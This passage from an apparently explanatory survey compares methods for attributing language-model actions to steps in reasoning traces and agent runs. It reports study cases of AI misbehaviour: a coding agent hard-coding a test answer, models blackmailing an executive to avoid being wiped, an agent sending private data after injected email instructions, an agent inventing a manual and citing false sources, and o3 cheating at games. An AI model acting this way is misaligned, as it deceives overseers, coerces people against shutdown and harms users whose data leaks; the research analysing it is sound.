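The margins in the table come from the usual formula for a proportion. If the true chance is *p*, an estimate from *n* rollouts has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). T2's advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so with 100 rollouts for each its standard error is

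√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/100) ≈ 0.065

Doubling this gives a 95% margin of about 0.13, so the true advantage plausibly lies between 0.27 and 0.53. O2's advantage could easily be zero. T2's advantage is 0.16 larger than T3's, with a margin of 0.15 on the difference, so 100 rollouts per cut are barely enough to tell which step matters more.

Filtering out rollouts that repeat the original step's meaning leaves less data for the comparison. If 70 of 100 rollouts from before T3 repeat it, only 30 remain. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts differ from the original, so the steps that the context makes almost inevitable are the hardest to score. Long traces also produce false positives. If an investigator tests 144 sentences at the usual 5% level and none has any effect, about seven will appear to have one.

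The traces in Thought Anchors averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 rollouts per sentence makes about 14,400 rollouts per trace. Rollouts from earlier sentences are longer. If they average half the length of the trace, the model must write about 30 million tokens to explain one trace. The total grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has both more sentences to resample from and longer continuations. A trace of 20,000 tokens with sentences of the same length would need about 685 million tokens, plus every tool call in every rollout.

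### Resampling an agent's run

For agents, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats each action and its tool result as a step. The software restores the agent's message history at a chosen step, and the agent chooses again and continues to the end. An investigator can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model from that point. Of these changes, replacing the tool result would show how important O1 is.

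Shah's basic score compares the reruns with what happened in the original run, rather than with reruns from the next step. Redoing an early step means redoing all the later ones too, so the early step's score can include their effect. If the shortcut-prone agent hard-codes the answer in 30% of reruns from T1, redoing T1 lowers the rate from 100% to 30% and gives T1 a score of 0.70. But T1 only ran the test, and the agent avoids the shortcut in the other reruns because it also redoes T2 and T3.

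Shah therefore selects the last step that makes a detectable difference when redone, and calls it the point of commitment. In the failing-test run, redoing T3 gives a score of 0.25 and redoing the final edit gives 0.01, so with 100 reruns the rule would normally select T3. But the selection depends on the number of reruns. With 1,000, about ten would avoid the hard-coded edit, which is enough to detect the 0.01 effect, so the rule would select the final edit instead. Requiring a minimum effect size, as Du and colleagues do, would prevent this.

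Shah tested the rule on small artificial systems with known causes, and it identified the right step. The demonstrations with agents used simulated tools, and Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar procedure to test diagnoses of failed runs. A model picks one step and proposes a replacement action. The environment returns to its exact state before that step, and the agent continues from the replacement without further help. The score is the share of replays, out of several, in which the agent completes the task. A successful replacement shows that changing the step could have rescued the run, but does not by itself show that the step caused the failure.

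Runs soon become hard to compare in detail. In the web-agent study discussed earlier, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), the original and altered runs chose the same action one step after the change in only 28% of cases, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52 (1 means the same words). Investigators can still count the outcomes of these runs, but they can't easily match individual sentences between them.

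For conversations, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute. It changes one of the model's replies and then replays the user's later messages exactly as recorded. This removes one source of variation, but a real user might have responded differently to the new reply.

### Resilience

An idea that resampling removes from one step can come back later and hide the step's effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistently ideas return. They resample from a sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they resample again from that sentence. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its idea survives.

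They also define a stricter importance score, "counterfactual++". The ordinary score requires only that the replacement sentence differ from the original. The stricter one uses only rollouts in which nothing similar appears at that position or anywhere later:

importance++(*S*) = *D*(outcomes when the idea never appears ‖ outcomes when *S* is kept)

This avoids the problem of returning ideas but introduces a selection effect. An agent that hard-codes 42 will nearly always write down the plan first. If the investigator keeps only the rollouts that never mention a constant, nearly all of them will end in a repair, and T2 will look extremely important. Part of that score comes from T2's influence, but part comes from the filter removing rollouts in which the agent reached the same plan by another route. The high scores that Macar and colleagues report for planning sentences may be inflated for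 the same reason.

Repeated resampling also adds to the compute required. Macar and colleagues consider the approach better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring an agent while it works.

### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues used these scores to test whether a model's stated reason for an action causes that action. In their scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe the system at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair.

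The experiment used four open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. For each model, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and ran 100 rollouts from every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, finding leverage over Kyle or self-preservation.

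Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes, each with a probability near one half, a KL divergence of that size would mean a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. A single comparison with 100 rollouts on each side could not detect such a shift, so the finding depends on averaging over many sentences. Planning sentences had higher importance. Inserting new self-preservation sentences into the traces also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

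Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences look more like rationalisations than causes, and that the result casts doubt on the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. The evidence for the first claim is good, because the sentences scored close to zero on the stricter score even though its selection effect would, if anything, tend to make them look important. This assumes that talk of survival goes along with blackmail.

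The second claim needs more evidence than that, because a motive can influence every rollout without appearing in a particular sentence. The system prompt tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", and the emails say that a wipe is about to end that ability. Both are present in every rollout, so removing "My primary goal is survival" leaves the model with the same reasons to resist the wipe.

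The sentence categories also split up the motive. The study's example of a planning sentence is a plan to expose Kyle's affair "unless he cancels the wipe", which includes both a method and a purpose, avoiding the wipe. The researchers remove both when they remove the sentence, but count the whole effect as planning. Under the labelling instructions, plans that emphasise self-preservation belong in the self-preservation category, but this example shows how hard it is to draw the line.

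The researchers acknowledge part of this by describing the result as a null finding and accepting that the model's internal representations may not match its text. They still treat the sentences' weak effect as evidence against the motive, because they argue that models generally need to write down their goals when reasoning about complicated situations. That argument is weaker when the prompt already supplies the goal.

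A better test of the motive would be to remove the planned wipe, or announce that an identical copy of Alex would carry on the work, and see whether the blackmail stopped. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) judge why a model misbehaved by considering its behaviour in nearby runs and in changed versions of the scenario, as well as what it wrote in its reasoning. They also note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests, so older models' rates are a poor guide to how its current models behave.

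### Inserting sentences from inside and outside the model

Many earlier experiments tested reasoning by adding a handwritten sentence to the trace. Macar and colleagues compared this with an on-policy method. They tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt, ethical concerns or the possibility of another approach. The sentences came from four sources:

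- the researchers, who wrote them by hand
- another model's traces
- the same model's traces from other runs
- the same model at the point of insertion, resampled until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning

Only the last source is on-policy. Text from the same model can still be off-policy if it comes from a different context.

Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases they eliminated the behaviour. In a 2026 presentation of *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction, in which the model treats the new sentence as irrelevant or not its own, and ignores or overwrites it.

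The immediate effects differed much less. The researchers examined the text just before and after each insertion and recorded whether the model changed its plan. The last column comes from a similar experiment on mathematics problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing | Plan changed: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, resampled at that point | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |
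| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another context | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |

In the blackmail scenario, the resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than off-policy sentences did. They had no visible effect in 11% of cases, compared with 25% to 28% for off-policy sentences, but much of that difference came from cases where the model acknowledged the sentence and then kept to its plan. One possible explanation for the larger difference in final actions is that the model soon returns to its original plan after an off-policy insertion. The immediate measurements cover only 128 characters on either side of the inserted sentence, too few to confirm this.

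In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan more often than resampled ones, and the model ignored 9% of them, compared with 32% of the resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. So off-policy sentences, such as handwritten ones, do not always have a weaker effect.

Handwritten and resampled sentences also differ in content. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere, while a resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea before it, which may make it more persuasive. The researchers also had an agent choose sentences with access to the model's log probabilities, but these still had less effect than resampled ones, so making the text more probable was not enough to match their effect. Whatever the explanation, a handwritten objection that fails to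 stop the blackmail is weak evidence that doubt doesn't affect what the model does, because a doubt the model produced itself might have stopped it.

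## Deleting, masking or rewriting steps in a fixed trace

Another family of methods measures local causality, meaning how strongly the later words of one recorded trace depend on an earlier step when all the other words stay fixed. These methods take less compute because one forward pass can score every token of an existing text.

### Removing one unit at a time

AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, has five stages:

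1. Split the prompt into units *x*₁, *x*₂, ... and the model's output into units *y*₁, *y*₂, .... In the experiments, an output unit was usually a paragraph.
2. Remove one unit and join up the text on either side.
3. Run the model over the shortened text and record the average log probability per token of every later output unit.
4. Put the unit back and repeat with the next one.
5. For each output unit, fit a linear equation that predicts its log probability from the earlier units that are present.

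For output unit *y*ₜ, the equation is

log *p*(*y*ₜ) ≈ γₜ + Σ αₛₜ *I*(*x*ₛ) + Σ βᵤₜ *I*(*y*ᵤ)

The first sum covers the prompt units and the second covers the output units before *y*ₜ. *I* is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing, and γₜ is a constant. The α and β values are the importance scores. A positive score means the earlier unit made the later one more likely, and a negative score means less likely.

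The default version removes one unit at a time and doesn't penalize large scores, so the equation fits the data exactly. Each score is then the fall in the later unit's log probability when the earlier unit is removed, like Qian and colleagues' Drop score.

In the coding run, the scores might look like this (invented figures, with the final edit treated as a single token):

| Unit removed | Effect on T2 | Effect on T3 | Effect on the final edit |
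|---|---|---|---|
| O1: "expected 42, got 41" | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| T2: considers returning 42 | | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| O2: the file holds unclear code | | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| T3: decides to return 42 | | | 0.28 |

The other columns show that T2 depended on O1, and that T3 depended on T2 and O2, whereas the last column alone suggests that only T3 matters. An investigator can't multiply the scores along the route from O1 through T2 and T3 to get O1's total effect, because the 0.60 measures the effect on T3 of deleting T2, not of making T2 less likely.

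AttriCoT needs one pass for each unit and one for the original text, and each pass covers all the later units at once. For a trace of average length in Thought Anchors, the model processes about 600,000 tokens, whereas resampling requires it to generate about 30 million. A longer trace needs more passes and longer ones, so the token count still grows with the square of the trace's length. The method also needs log probabilities for the raw trace, which in practice mostly limits it to open-weight models.

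Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH500), science and general knowledge (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), using traces from four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each output unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how far the output unit's log probability fell. A larger fall counted as a better ranking. They compared it with the masking method from Thought Anchors, explained below, and with language models prompted to rank the units.

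AttriCoT beat masking in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.3% and 21%. The exception was Qwen3-8B on the logic puzzles, where it lost by 0.2%; margins on those puzzles were under 4% for every model. AttriCoT scored 1.3 to 2.3 times as high as the best prompted rankings, some of which came from the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The test favours AttriCoT over masking, because AttriCoT's score is itself a fall in log probability after a deletion. The weak results from prompting suggest that these dependencies are hard to identify from a trace's text, at least for a model that has to answer with a bare list.

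The scores also show that a unit's influence generally drops quickly over the next few units and then levels off. The prompt's influence is highest at the start of the output, falls, and rises again in the middle or later part. Wei and colleagues interpret the later rise as the model checking its answer against the question, but they have not yet confirmed this.

A linear equation adds up the effects of missing units, so it cannot represent two units that can each substitute for the other. In the earlier example of overlapping causes, removing T2 lowers the edit's log probability by 0.01 and removing T3 lowers it by 0.28. The equation therefore predicts that removing both lowers it by 0.29, but the actual drop is 1.04.

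Wei and colleagues also tried a version that uses half its passes to remove random pairs of units. If it removed T2 and T3 together, the regression would raise their scores, to about 0.39 and 0.65 in the simplest case. But a trace with 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and this version would test only 100 of them. In the experiments, this version changed the results by at most about 1%.

Deletion also leaves text that no agent would have written. Without O1, the number 42 first appears in T2, and the log contains a tool call with no result. Part of the fall in T2's log probability may come from this gap in the log rather than from the loss of the number.

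The scores also don't cover the traces the agent could have written instead. O2 scores only 0.03 for the final edit because T3 already states the decision, even though O2 made the largest difference of any step in the resampling figures. Someone who used AttriCoT to decide whether to tidy the file would therefore probably leave it as it was.

### Receiver heads

An investigator with access to a model's internals can look at attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into the computation for the current one. Each Transformer layer has several attention heads. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far and takes in information from each in proportion to its weight.

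Bogdan and colleagues used these weights to look for important sentences in the 20 mathematical traces they had resampled from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. For each of the model's 1,920 heads, they averaged the weights between every pair of sentences and calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four positions later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on just a few sentences. They identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

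Heads whose attention was concentrated in one half of the problems tended to show the same pattern in the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 heads with the most concentrated attention, called receiver heads, mostly attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Receiver heads attended most to sentences containing plans, doubts or checks of earlier work, and very little to calculations. Plans and doubts also ranked high in importance under resampling, but self-checks ranked low.

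Attention shows where information could have come from, but not whether that information changed anything. To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues switched off 512 of them, and the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 mostly different heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%. When they switched off 256 heads instead, accuracy was 49% for receiver heads and 53% for the comparison heads, too close to tell apart. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important for reasoning than other heads, but the experiment doesn't show that any particular sentence they attend to affected the answer.

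A sentence's position also affects its score. Later sentences share the same total weight with more text, which lowers their scores, but the sentences that follow them are closer on average, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but they corrected for it only by ignoring the nearest sentences.

*ATTNPO* (2026) uses attention to shorten reasoning traces. Three language models label steps as essential or redundant, and the method keeps only the labels on which all three agree. It then looks for attention heads that focus on the essential steps while the model writes its final answer. These attention scores take little extra compute, since the model computes the weights anyway. But the heads are chosen using other models' labels, and the steps labeled essential may not be the ones the answer depended on.

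### Blocking attention

Bogdan and colleagues tested a sentence's effect by preventing all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head, while leaving the text unchanged. They measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block, then averaged its logarithm over the tokens in each later sentence. Repeating this for each sentence gives a score for every pair of sentences. Like AttriCoT's scores, these leave out any effect the earlier sentence had on the wording of the text between the two.

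The method is easiest to follow in the base-16 problem from the resampling experiments, where the model first got 20 bits and later the correct 19. Three links stood out:

- Sentence 12, the decision to recheck the first answer, affected sentence 43, which states the new answer of 19 bits. The model then wrote "There's a discrepancy here."
- Sentence 43 affected sentence 65, "So, why is there a difference?"
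- Sentence 12 also affected sentence 66, which offers an explanation: "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted."

Bogdan and colleagues see this as self-correction, in which two conflicting answers lead the model to look for an explanation. They found a similar pattern in the arithmetic. Sentence 32, which computes the decimal value, affected both the later decision to check the calculations and the sentence that confirmed the result.

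The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 may also have a simpler explanation. Sentence 12 already mentions that a leading zero might affect the count, so the model may just have returned to that idea. It also hadn't settled on an answer at sentence 66. Two sentences later it went back to 20 bits, and the right answer was still unresolved in sentence 71. Bogdan and colleagues chose these links from about 2,700 pairs of sentences, and with that many pairs, a coherent story is easy to find.

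Across all 20 traces, the blocking scores had an average correlation of 0.20 with the resampling scores, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling scores also include indirect effects and sampling noise. They also acknowledge that blocking makes the model process information unlike anything it normally encounters. With correlations this low, the two methods will often rank different links as strongest.

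*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) uses a much narrower block. The method selects eight points in a trace where the model's next-token probabilities are uncertain or shift sharply. It hides one earlier chunk of 16 tokens from each point, but not from any other position. It then measures whether the chunk had been pushing the probabilities in the trace's overall direction, which Chang defines as the change in log probabilities from the first point to the last. This disturbs the model less than a full block, but the tokens in between can still attend to the chunk and pass its information on to the point.

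Chang tested this on 24 mathematics problems with four small models. The top 5% of chunks accounted for about 23% to 28% of the total score, so influence was moderately concentrated. However, the ranking depended heavily on the settings. When four points were used instead of eight, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 with the original. An investigator using another method on the same traces would often have named different chunks, since agreement with other methods ranged from 0.53 for a gradient-based method down to 0.04 for a form of activation patching.

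### Rewriting a step

An investigator can avoid leaving a gap by replacing a step with its opposite. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tried this with an agent based on GPT-4o. A second model rewrites one step by flipping its logic, reversing a fact, negating a premise or swapping cause and effect. The agent then continues from the rewritten step, so only the text before it stays fixed. A judge model rates the similarity *S* of the old and new answers between 0 and 1, and the agent's faithfulness score is

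φ = 1 − *S*

Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answer stays nearly the same despite a strong contradiction. In the reported experiments, the rewriting model always flipped the logic of the first step.

| Type of question | Average faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.06 | 92% |
| Science | 0.03 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.33 | 20% |

In one case, the rewritten step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh concludes that the model answers factual questions from what it has memorised, not from the reasoning it displays.

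The results support the weaker conclusion that one false statement at the start rarely overrides the model's existing knowledge. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often corrected the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. That correction is part of the reasoning, and the answer may well have depended on it. Contradictions written by another model are also off-policy, and the blackmail experiments showed that models can readily discard such text. The sample size is also unclear. The paper mentions 500 queries and 30 audited traces, but the percentages in the table would require a sample of at least 40.

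Rewriting a step has a much larger effect when the model has no memorised answer to return to. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among made-up words, and the model wrote down the result of each lookup. They then replaced one result with another word that, according to the facts in the prompt, led to a different final answer. The model switched to that answer in 88.2% of cases.

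They then repeated the test without changing the text. Instead, they replaced the activations at the place where the model had written the original result with activations from a run with the other result. The model gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the activations in a random place. The gap between the two tests was largest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points for problems with two lookups, compared with about 7 for those with six.

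Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that rewriting overstates how much a model's answer depends on its stated steps. The gap between the two methods could also mean that activation patching understates this dependence. They changed activations one layer at a time, so the earlier layers still processed the original word. When they patched the relevant fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. The model could hardly have answered without that fact, so some of the failures probably come from the technique.

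### Unlearning a step

Deleting a fact from a trace doesn't remove it from the model's parameters, the trained numbers that store its knowledge, so a model that already knows the fact can still use it. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the parameters instead. For each step, they train a separate copy of the model to make that step less likely, and have the copy answer the question without any written reasoning. If the answer changes and the copy still works normally on other questions, they count the step as faithful.

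An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the step may never have mattered. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that the test also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. That excludes many of the difficult problems for which models most need the reasoning.

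Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, adapt the idea to long mathematical traces. They score a step *s* as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before *s* and make the model answer at once. Call this answer *a* and the text before the cut *h*.
2. Train a copy of the model to make *s* less likely after *h*, while keeping its predictions on other traces close to the original model's.
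3. Compare the average log probability per token that the two models give to *a* after *h*.

The step's credit is the size of the difference:

credit(*s*) = | log *p*(*a* | *h*) under the original model − log *p*(*a* | *h*) under the copy |

The words of *s* are never in the context during this comparison. The score measures whether the internal computation that would produce the step also supports the answer the model already favours. Li and colleagues chose this approach because, when text is deleted, later steps can still repeat the deleted information, and the model can reintroduce the deleted ideas if it rewrites those steps.

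Unlearning a high-credit step changed the model's answers much more often than unlearning a low-credit step from the same trace. Copies of the model that had unlearned either kind of step did about equally well on 25 unrelated problems, so the difference was probably not due to general damage to the model. In 50 correct traces, deleting the lowest-credit steps preserved accuracy better than deleting the steps with the lowest attention or uncertainty scores, especially when the researchers deleted a large share of the steps. They also used the credit scores to train models to write shorter traces. Average length on the mathematics tests fell by up to 62%, and average accuracy rose.

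These tests show that the scores help find unnecessary steps, but explaining a final action is a different task. The answer *a* is the one the model would give at the cut, which may not be its eventual answer. In the base-16 problem, a model interrupted before sentence 13 would probably have answered 20 bits. The score for sentence 13 would then measure its connection to that wrong answer, even though the sentence mattered because it led the model to the right one. The formula also takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether unlearning made the answer more or less likely.

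Li and colleagues leave out the step that states the final answer, which would be T3 in the coding run. Training a model not to write "I will return 42 directly" would probably also make it less likely to write 42 in the edit, whether or not the stated decision caused the edit.

Each score needs its own short training run and access to the model's weights. Li and colleagues did this for 1,000 traces from each model, then trained a separate model to predict which steps in other traces would have high credit. They acknowledge that unlearning only approximately removes a computation, so the meaning of a score depends on how completely and how selectively the training removed it.

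## Attributing an agent's action across thoughts, tool results and memory

An agent's history contains the user's messages, the agent's own thoughts, tool results and notes retrieved from memory. If an agent sends private data to a stranger, an investigator needs to know which of these prompted the action. Qian and colleagues score them all on one scale, the log probability of the action the agent took. They then apply their Drop and Hold scores to single sentences.

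### Revealing the history piece by piece

Deleting a step from the middle of a trace produces a history that the agent never saw. Qian and colleagues avoid this by rebuilding the history from the beginning:

1. Split the run into components *C*₁, *C*₂, ..., each of them one thought, tool call, tool result, user message or memory entry.
2. Show the model only *C*₁ and record the log probability it gives to the final action *a*.
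3. Add the next component and record the log probability again, until the whole history is in place.
4. Credit each component with the change that followed its arrival.

If ψᵢ is the log probability after the first *i* components, the gain of component *i* is *g*ᵢ:

ψᵢ = log *p*(*a* | *C*₁, ..., *C*ᵢ)

*g*ᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Like the advantages from resampling, the gains add up to the total rise in probability. A component that only repeats earlier information gets little credit, because the earlier copy has already raised the probability. Unlike the Shapley value, this method uses only the order in which the components occurred.

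Every context in the procedure existed at some point in the run, provided the agent kept its old thoughts. But the continuation is artificial, because the model has to score the final action as if it came immediately after the first tool result, where the agent would normally have gone on thinking.

The next stage looks inside the components with the largest gains. For each sentence *s* in such a component, the researchers add Drop and Hold, using only the history up to and including that component. The log probability under this history appears in both scores with opposite signs, so it cancels:

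Drop(*s*) + Hold(*s*) = log *p*(*a* | *s* alone) − log *p*(*a* | *C*₁, ..., *C*ᵢ without *s*)

A sentence therefore scores high if it supports the action better by itself than the rest of the history does without it. This favours sentences that share words with the action. When a sentence is tested by itself, the model's input also lacks the system prompt and the tool descriptions, so the model may give a very low probability to any correctly formatted tool call. That lowers every sentence's score, so it changes the scores more than their ranking.

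### Eight constructed runs

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, and used the same model to compute the scores. They designed seven of the scenarios themselves and took the Belarus question from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The agent behaved properly in four runs. In the other four it did something undesirable, but no tool or program reported an error.

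| Scenario | Final action | Component with the highest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending advice | Recommends a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal | The user's report that an earlier expensive purchase paid off |
| Parcel delivery | Moves the delivery from the front door to the garage | The agent's retrieval of its memory after the user reports heavy rain |
| Fitness coaching | Recommends low-impact exercises | The agent's own earlier reply about the user's knee injury |
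| Reading an email | Sends private address data to an outsider | The email, which contains instructions to do so |
| Questions about a memo | Answers correctly | The user's request, followed by the text of the memo |
| Research question | Gives the wrong answer, Belarus | The first search results, which list a Belarusian title |
| Training manual | Invents a manual after failing to find the report it needs | The user's request |
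| Cost calculation | Gives the correct total | The contents of the procurement file |

In the spending case, the agent first suggested cheaper alternatives to a gaming laptop. The user bought the laptop anyway and reported a month later that it had saved and earned money. When the user then asked about an ergonomic chair, the agent recommended buying it. The highest-scoring sentence in the user's report was about the laptop's performance helping the user earn $800, followed by a remark that buying high-quality tools sometimes saves money. The agent referred to this experience in its reply, and Qian and colleagues conclude that a single success drove the recommendation.

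The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. The user told the laptop story before mentioning any chair, so the story's gain measures how much more likely the model became to recommend a chair that the user had not yet asked about. A direct test would remove the laptop story, keep the question about the chair, and count how often the agent still recommends buying the chair. The researchers did not run this test.

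In the delivery run, the user reports a storm, the agent writes "Heavy Rain" and a high risk level into its memory, and it bases its decision on those entries. The memory retrieval gets the highest gain, although most people would name the storm report as the cause. In the fitness run, the agent's reply about the injury scores higher than the user's own account of it. One reason may be that the agent's text is closer in wording to what it does later. To find the original source, an investigator can repeat the procedure with the memory entry as the action to explain, and continue back until the highest-scoring component comes from outside the agent.

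The Belarus run is harder to interpret. In the component with the second-highest gain, sentences in which the agent admitted that it still had not found the answer also scored highly. Qian and colleagues think this shows that the agent was partly aware of the problem but that its doubts did not outweigh the early search result. But a high score means that a sentence supports the action. Admitting failure may have made the agent more likely to stop searching and guess, in which case the doubts contributed to the wrong answer.

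In the run where the agent wrote a manual, it said it had used "alternative sources", but the scores attribute the manual's content to details in the user's own request. Comparing an agent's account of its sources with the attribution helps catch invented sources. The scores explain where the content came from, but not why the agent wrote a manual instead of admitting that it had found nothing. They cover every word of a long document, so the few tokens that mark the decision to go ahead contribute very little.

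Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. To compare methods numerically, the researchers then checked whether each method's top-ranked sentence was among those kept.

| Method | Top sentence matches | One of the top three matches |
|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 94% | 100% |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 81% | 94% |
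| ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear equation | 81% | 94% |

All these rates are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the comparison covered 16 components. If so, Drop plus Hold found a matching sentence in 15 of them and the other methods in 13, which is too small a difference to rank the methods. The people also couldn't know which sentences affected the model, so agreement with them shows only that an explanation looks reasonable. Keeping only unanimous choices limits the test to the most obvious sentences. The comparison also starts from components that the first stage has already selected, so it doesn't test the component gains. The only evidence for those gains is the eight case studies.

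### The failing test again

Suppose an investigator applies the method to the coding agent that was more inclined to take shortcuts. The table gives invented log probabilities for the exact edit the agent made, next to the advantages that resampling gave for the same run.

| Last component shown | Log probability of the edit | Probability | Gain | Advantage from resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
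| O1: "expected 42, got 41" | −6.0 | 0.2% | | |
| T2: considers returning 42 and opens the file | −4.5 | 1.1% | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| O2: the file holds unclear code | −4.3 | 1.4% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| T3: decides to return 42 | −0.4 | 67% | 3.9 | 0.24 |

T3 receives 70% of the gain in log probability after O1, while resampling gives the largest share to T2. After T2, the exact edit has a probability of 1.1%, but 70% of reruns from that point end in a hard-coded answer. An agent that has just opened a file will normally read it and think before editing, so an immediate edit is unlikely even if the agent will probably make one later. The log probability also covers only one of the many ways to hard-code 42, which can differ in their comments or variable names.

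The gain measures how much a step helps the model write this particular edit next. The agent announces the edit in T3, so T3's gain is large. Resampling measures how much a step raises the chance that the run eventually ends in any hard-coded answer, and T2 raises that chance more than T3 does. Gains are therefore useful for checking whether the edit followed from the agent's stated plan, while resampling is useful for preventing shortcuts, because the agent is already 75% likely to take one by the time it writes T3.

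An investigator could make the gains more informative by splitting the action's log probability into one part for the decision to start an edit now and another for the edit's content. Suppose the −4.3 after O2 consists of −2.5 for starting an edit and −1.8 for its content, and the −0.4 after T3 consists of −0.3 and −0.1. T3's gain of 3.9 then divides into 2.2 for the timing and 1.7 for the content. More than half of T3's credit would come from its being the last thing the agent wrote before acting.

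The method does better than deletion on O1, because the error message is the first place 42 appears when the investigator reveals the history in order. If the log probability was −9.0 before the error message, O1's gain is 3.0, the second largest after T3's.

Even the whole history does not fully explain the action. Given that history, this exact edit has a log-probability of −0.4, so the model would write it two times in three. Chance therefore also played a part in producing these words.

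### Resampling whole actions through a restricted interface

Component gains, like AttriCoT's scores, mostly require open-weight models. With o3 and GPT-5, which are closed, Gerson and Aditya reran the agent from points between whole actions. For an action *A*ᵢ, which includes the reasoning before a tool call, the call and its result, they define

importance(*A*ᵢ) = E[*m* | *A*₀, ..., *A*ᵢ] − E[*m* | *A*₀, ..., *A*ᵢ₋₁]

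Here E is the average over reruns and *m* is the outcome of interest. This is the advantage from the resampling experiments, with a whole action as the step. The researchers used 20 reruns for each average and measured the outcome as

hint ratio = runs that take a hint / (runs that take a hint + runs that cheat)

If an agent does both, only what it does first counts. The ratio excludes runs that do neither.

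The games included hints because without them the models cheated either almost never or almost always, which left little variation to explain. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or loss lost one point. If a hint took away, say, 7 points, an agent could still finish ahead by using one and winning.

The researchers first looked for patterns across many o3 runs by having another model label each action, then comparing runs that ended in cheating, a hint or neither. Runs ended in cheating more often when o3 tried to read the source code of its opponent or the hint engine. These attempts always failed with an error message because the researchers had compiled the code.

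They then reran four randomly chosen o3 runs action by action: two that had ended in cheating and two that had ended with a hint. In both cheating runs, the failed attempt to read the code had the largest effect. In both hint runs, the largest effects came where o3 went straight to the practice game instead. In one of these, the hint ratio rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over this part.

The attempt gave o3 no information about the code, so new knowledge of the code cannot explain why the attempt led to cheating. Trying to read the code might have put o3 in the habit of looking for ways around the game, or the error might have closed off one option and made others more attractive. The thought before the attempt might have mattered more than the attempt itself. Gerson and Aditya leave the question open. They note that the actions before this fork were almost identical in all the runs, so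 no earlier action could account for the difference. o3's choice at the fork may have been chance.

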